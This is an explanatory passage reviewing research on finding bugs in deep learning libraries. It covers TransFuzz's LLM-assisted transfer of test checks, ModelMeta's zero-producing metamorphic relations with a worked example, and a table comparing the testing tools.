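*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents TransFuzz, a tool that writes a new check for each test instead of relying on a second version. TransFuzz gives a language model an old bug report and its fix. The model extracts the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and the check that revealed it. TransFuzz then looks for functions with similar descriptions and has a language model adapt the test to each one.

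In one case, the old bug was in a PyTorch feature that should change a setting temporarily but changed it for the whole program. TransFuzz found a similar feature and wrote a test that reads the setting before and after using the feature. The two values should match, so the test doesn't need to compare results across processors or libraries.

A rule that holds for one function may be false for another. Multiplication gives the same answer in either order, so a test can swap the two numbers and expect no change. TransFuzz once transferred this rule to the remainder function, even though 5 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 2 and 3 divided by 5 leaves 3. To catch such mistakes, TransFuzz records what happens during the test and uses a language model to judge whether the check makes sense for the new function. In this case, the model rejected the test.

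TransFuzz found 79 new bugs: 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes in PyTorch, 19 crashes in MindSpore and four in TensorFlow. Twelve have CVE numbers. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs. Twenty-three of them had been in PyTorch for more than three years.

Seven of the silent bugs were misleading messages, and 14 were functions that did not work as expected in other ways, such as functions for setting random seeds that misbehaved under torch.compile. Only four were classed as wrong outputs, and two of those were in functions that report whether a feature is available. Many silent bugs therefore do not take the form of a numerical difference between processors, and the 96 per cent does not mean that processors share nearly all wrong calculations.

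### Adding a part that should change nothing

Model-level testers can also work without a second library. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Mu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents ModelMeta, a tool that starts from 17 published models and uses four metamorphic relations to change a model's structure without changing its output. Gandalf had used metamorphic relations to make models in two libraries comparable.

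One relation uses the fact that a square is never negative. Let a and b be two tensors in the model, y a later tensor, and g the output of any new layers the tester wants to insert. ModelMeta replaces y with

y′ = y + ReLU(−(a + b)²) × g.

Suppose a is (1, −2), b is (0.5, 1) and y is (4, 5). The sum of a and b is (1.5, −1), its square is (2.25, 1), and the negative of that is (−2.25, −1). ReLU turns both numbers into zero. If the new layers output (7, −3), multiplying that by the zeros gives (0, 0), and y′ is still (4, 5). Any other value of y′ points to a bug, even though nobody has worked out what the whole model should return.

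The other three relations also produce a zero. One subtracts a tensor from itself, and two use inequalities about absolute values, such as |a| + |b| ≥ |a + b|. A tester can insert almost any layer this way without writing a new relation for it.

But multiplying by zero hides numerical mistakes in the inserted layers. If they should output 7 and a faulty library gives 700, the product is zero in both cases. The gradient that reaches them in training is also zero, so an error in its size would be hidden too. If the layers correctly return infinity, multiplying by zero gives NaN, and the relation fails even though there is no bug. These relations can therefore expose crashes, excessive memory use and faults in the surrounding calculation, but they are a poor check on whether the inserted layers calculate correctly.

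ModelMeta found a bug in MindSpore with a generated model. It added a group of image-shrinking layers to an existing model, and a value in the added layers reached −1,048,576. The new model's output no longer matched the original's, and developers traced the error to the precision of MindSpore's multiplication.

ModelMeta also uses 18 relations from earlier tools that change the data or settings of a single function. These can check that function's results, but they accounted for only three of the 31 new bugs. Developers confirmed 27 of the 31 and fixed 11. At least two faults, in MindSpore's flattening layer and PyTorch's ReLU6, closely resemble bugs found by the modified COMET, so the two tools' totals may overlap.

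### Whole models against single functions

Mu and colleagues compared ModelMeta with COMET and Muffin, which generate models, and with EAGLE and Meta, which apply metamorphic relations to single functions. They limited every tool to 100 rounds. The bugs are those that developers had confirmed or were still considering, and the coverage figures are for PyTorch.

| Tool | Tests | Bugs | Confirmed | Lines covered | Functions covered | Seconds per test |
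|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelMeta | Models | 31 | 27 | 28.8% | 78.7% | 17.1 |
| COMET | Models | 9 | 5 | 25.4% | 67.1% | 7.7 |
| Muffin | Models | 0 | 0 | 23.4% | 58.4% | 16.3 |
| EAGLE | Single functions | 14 | 4 | 23.2% | 56.3% | 2.6 |
| Meta | Single functions | 4 | 2 | 18.9% | 52.1% | 0.01 |

Using models does not fully explain ModelMeta's clear lead, since EAGLE, which tests single functions, found more bugs than either COMET or Muffin, which use models. Seven of ModelMeta's bugs concerned memory, GPU use or speed, which the single-function tools do not monitor. The paper attributes ModelMeta's higher coverage mainly to functions that calculate losses and gradients. Giving each tool the same number of rounds also favours tools with slow tests. In the time ModelMeta needs for one test, EAGLE could run more than six and Meta well over a thousand.

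Time also matters when comparing guided and random choice. ModelMeta chooses its relations with QR-DQN, a learning method that estimates the range of rewards each choice might bring. Compared with random choice, QR-DQN reduced the share of invalid models from 16.8 to 9.4 per cent but raised the time per test from 12.6 to 17.1 seconds. Random choice would therefore produce about 238 valid models an hour, compared with 191 for QR-DQN. The guided models were more varied, especially when the seed model was complex, but the paper does not report how many bugs each method found.

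### What single calls cannot reach

Some failures do occur only when operators are combined. Mu and colleagues cite a TensorFlow model that combined a three-dimensional convolution with singular value decomposition, a way of factoring a matrix. Each function worked alone, but the combination produced NaN gradients in TensorFlow 2.5 and crashed TensorFlow 2.8. Compilers cause many more such bugs because they merge and rearrange neighbouring operators. Most of the PyTorch bugs found with NeuRI's assembled models took more than one operator to trigger.

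A model can also supply legal inputs that are hard to invent. PyTorch's MaxUnpool2d, which reverses a pooling step, needs a list of positions that the pooling layer MaxPool2d produces. A model with both layers provides this list automatically. FreeFuzz called MaxUnpool2d alone with random, illegal positions and still found a bug, which developers labelled high priority. The CPU version crashed, while the GPU version silently returned a wrong result. But *Free Lunch for Testing*, the FreeFuzz paper, acknowledges that testing functions one at a time may miss bugs that need a sequence of calls.

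A bug found with a generated model may also be detectable by testing a single function. ModelMeta found that ReLU6 returned zero when given NaN. A tester could check for this by calling ReLU6 directly with NaN, as XAMT does with many functions, although the ModelMeta paper argues that existing single-function methods could not have found the bug. The paper makes the same argument about a MindSpore function for resizing images, which failed because it did not support tensors whose shape can change during a run. Calling that function alone with such a tensor should also make it fail. In both cases, the model helped by creating a situation that the simpler tests had not tried.

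Muffin's evaluation offers a cleaner comparison because Gu and colleagues tested whole models and single layers with the same tool and libraries. Each kind of test exposed suspect layers that the other missed.

A test can also fall between an isolated call and a complete network. More than half of TransFuzz's silent bugs involved interactions between functions, but most of these occurred when a single function ran under torch.compile, under an older PyTorch compiler, or under vmap, which applies a function to a whole batch of inputs. Zhang and colleagues found them with short programs, without building a network.
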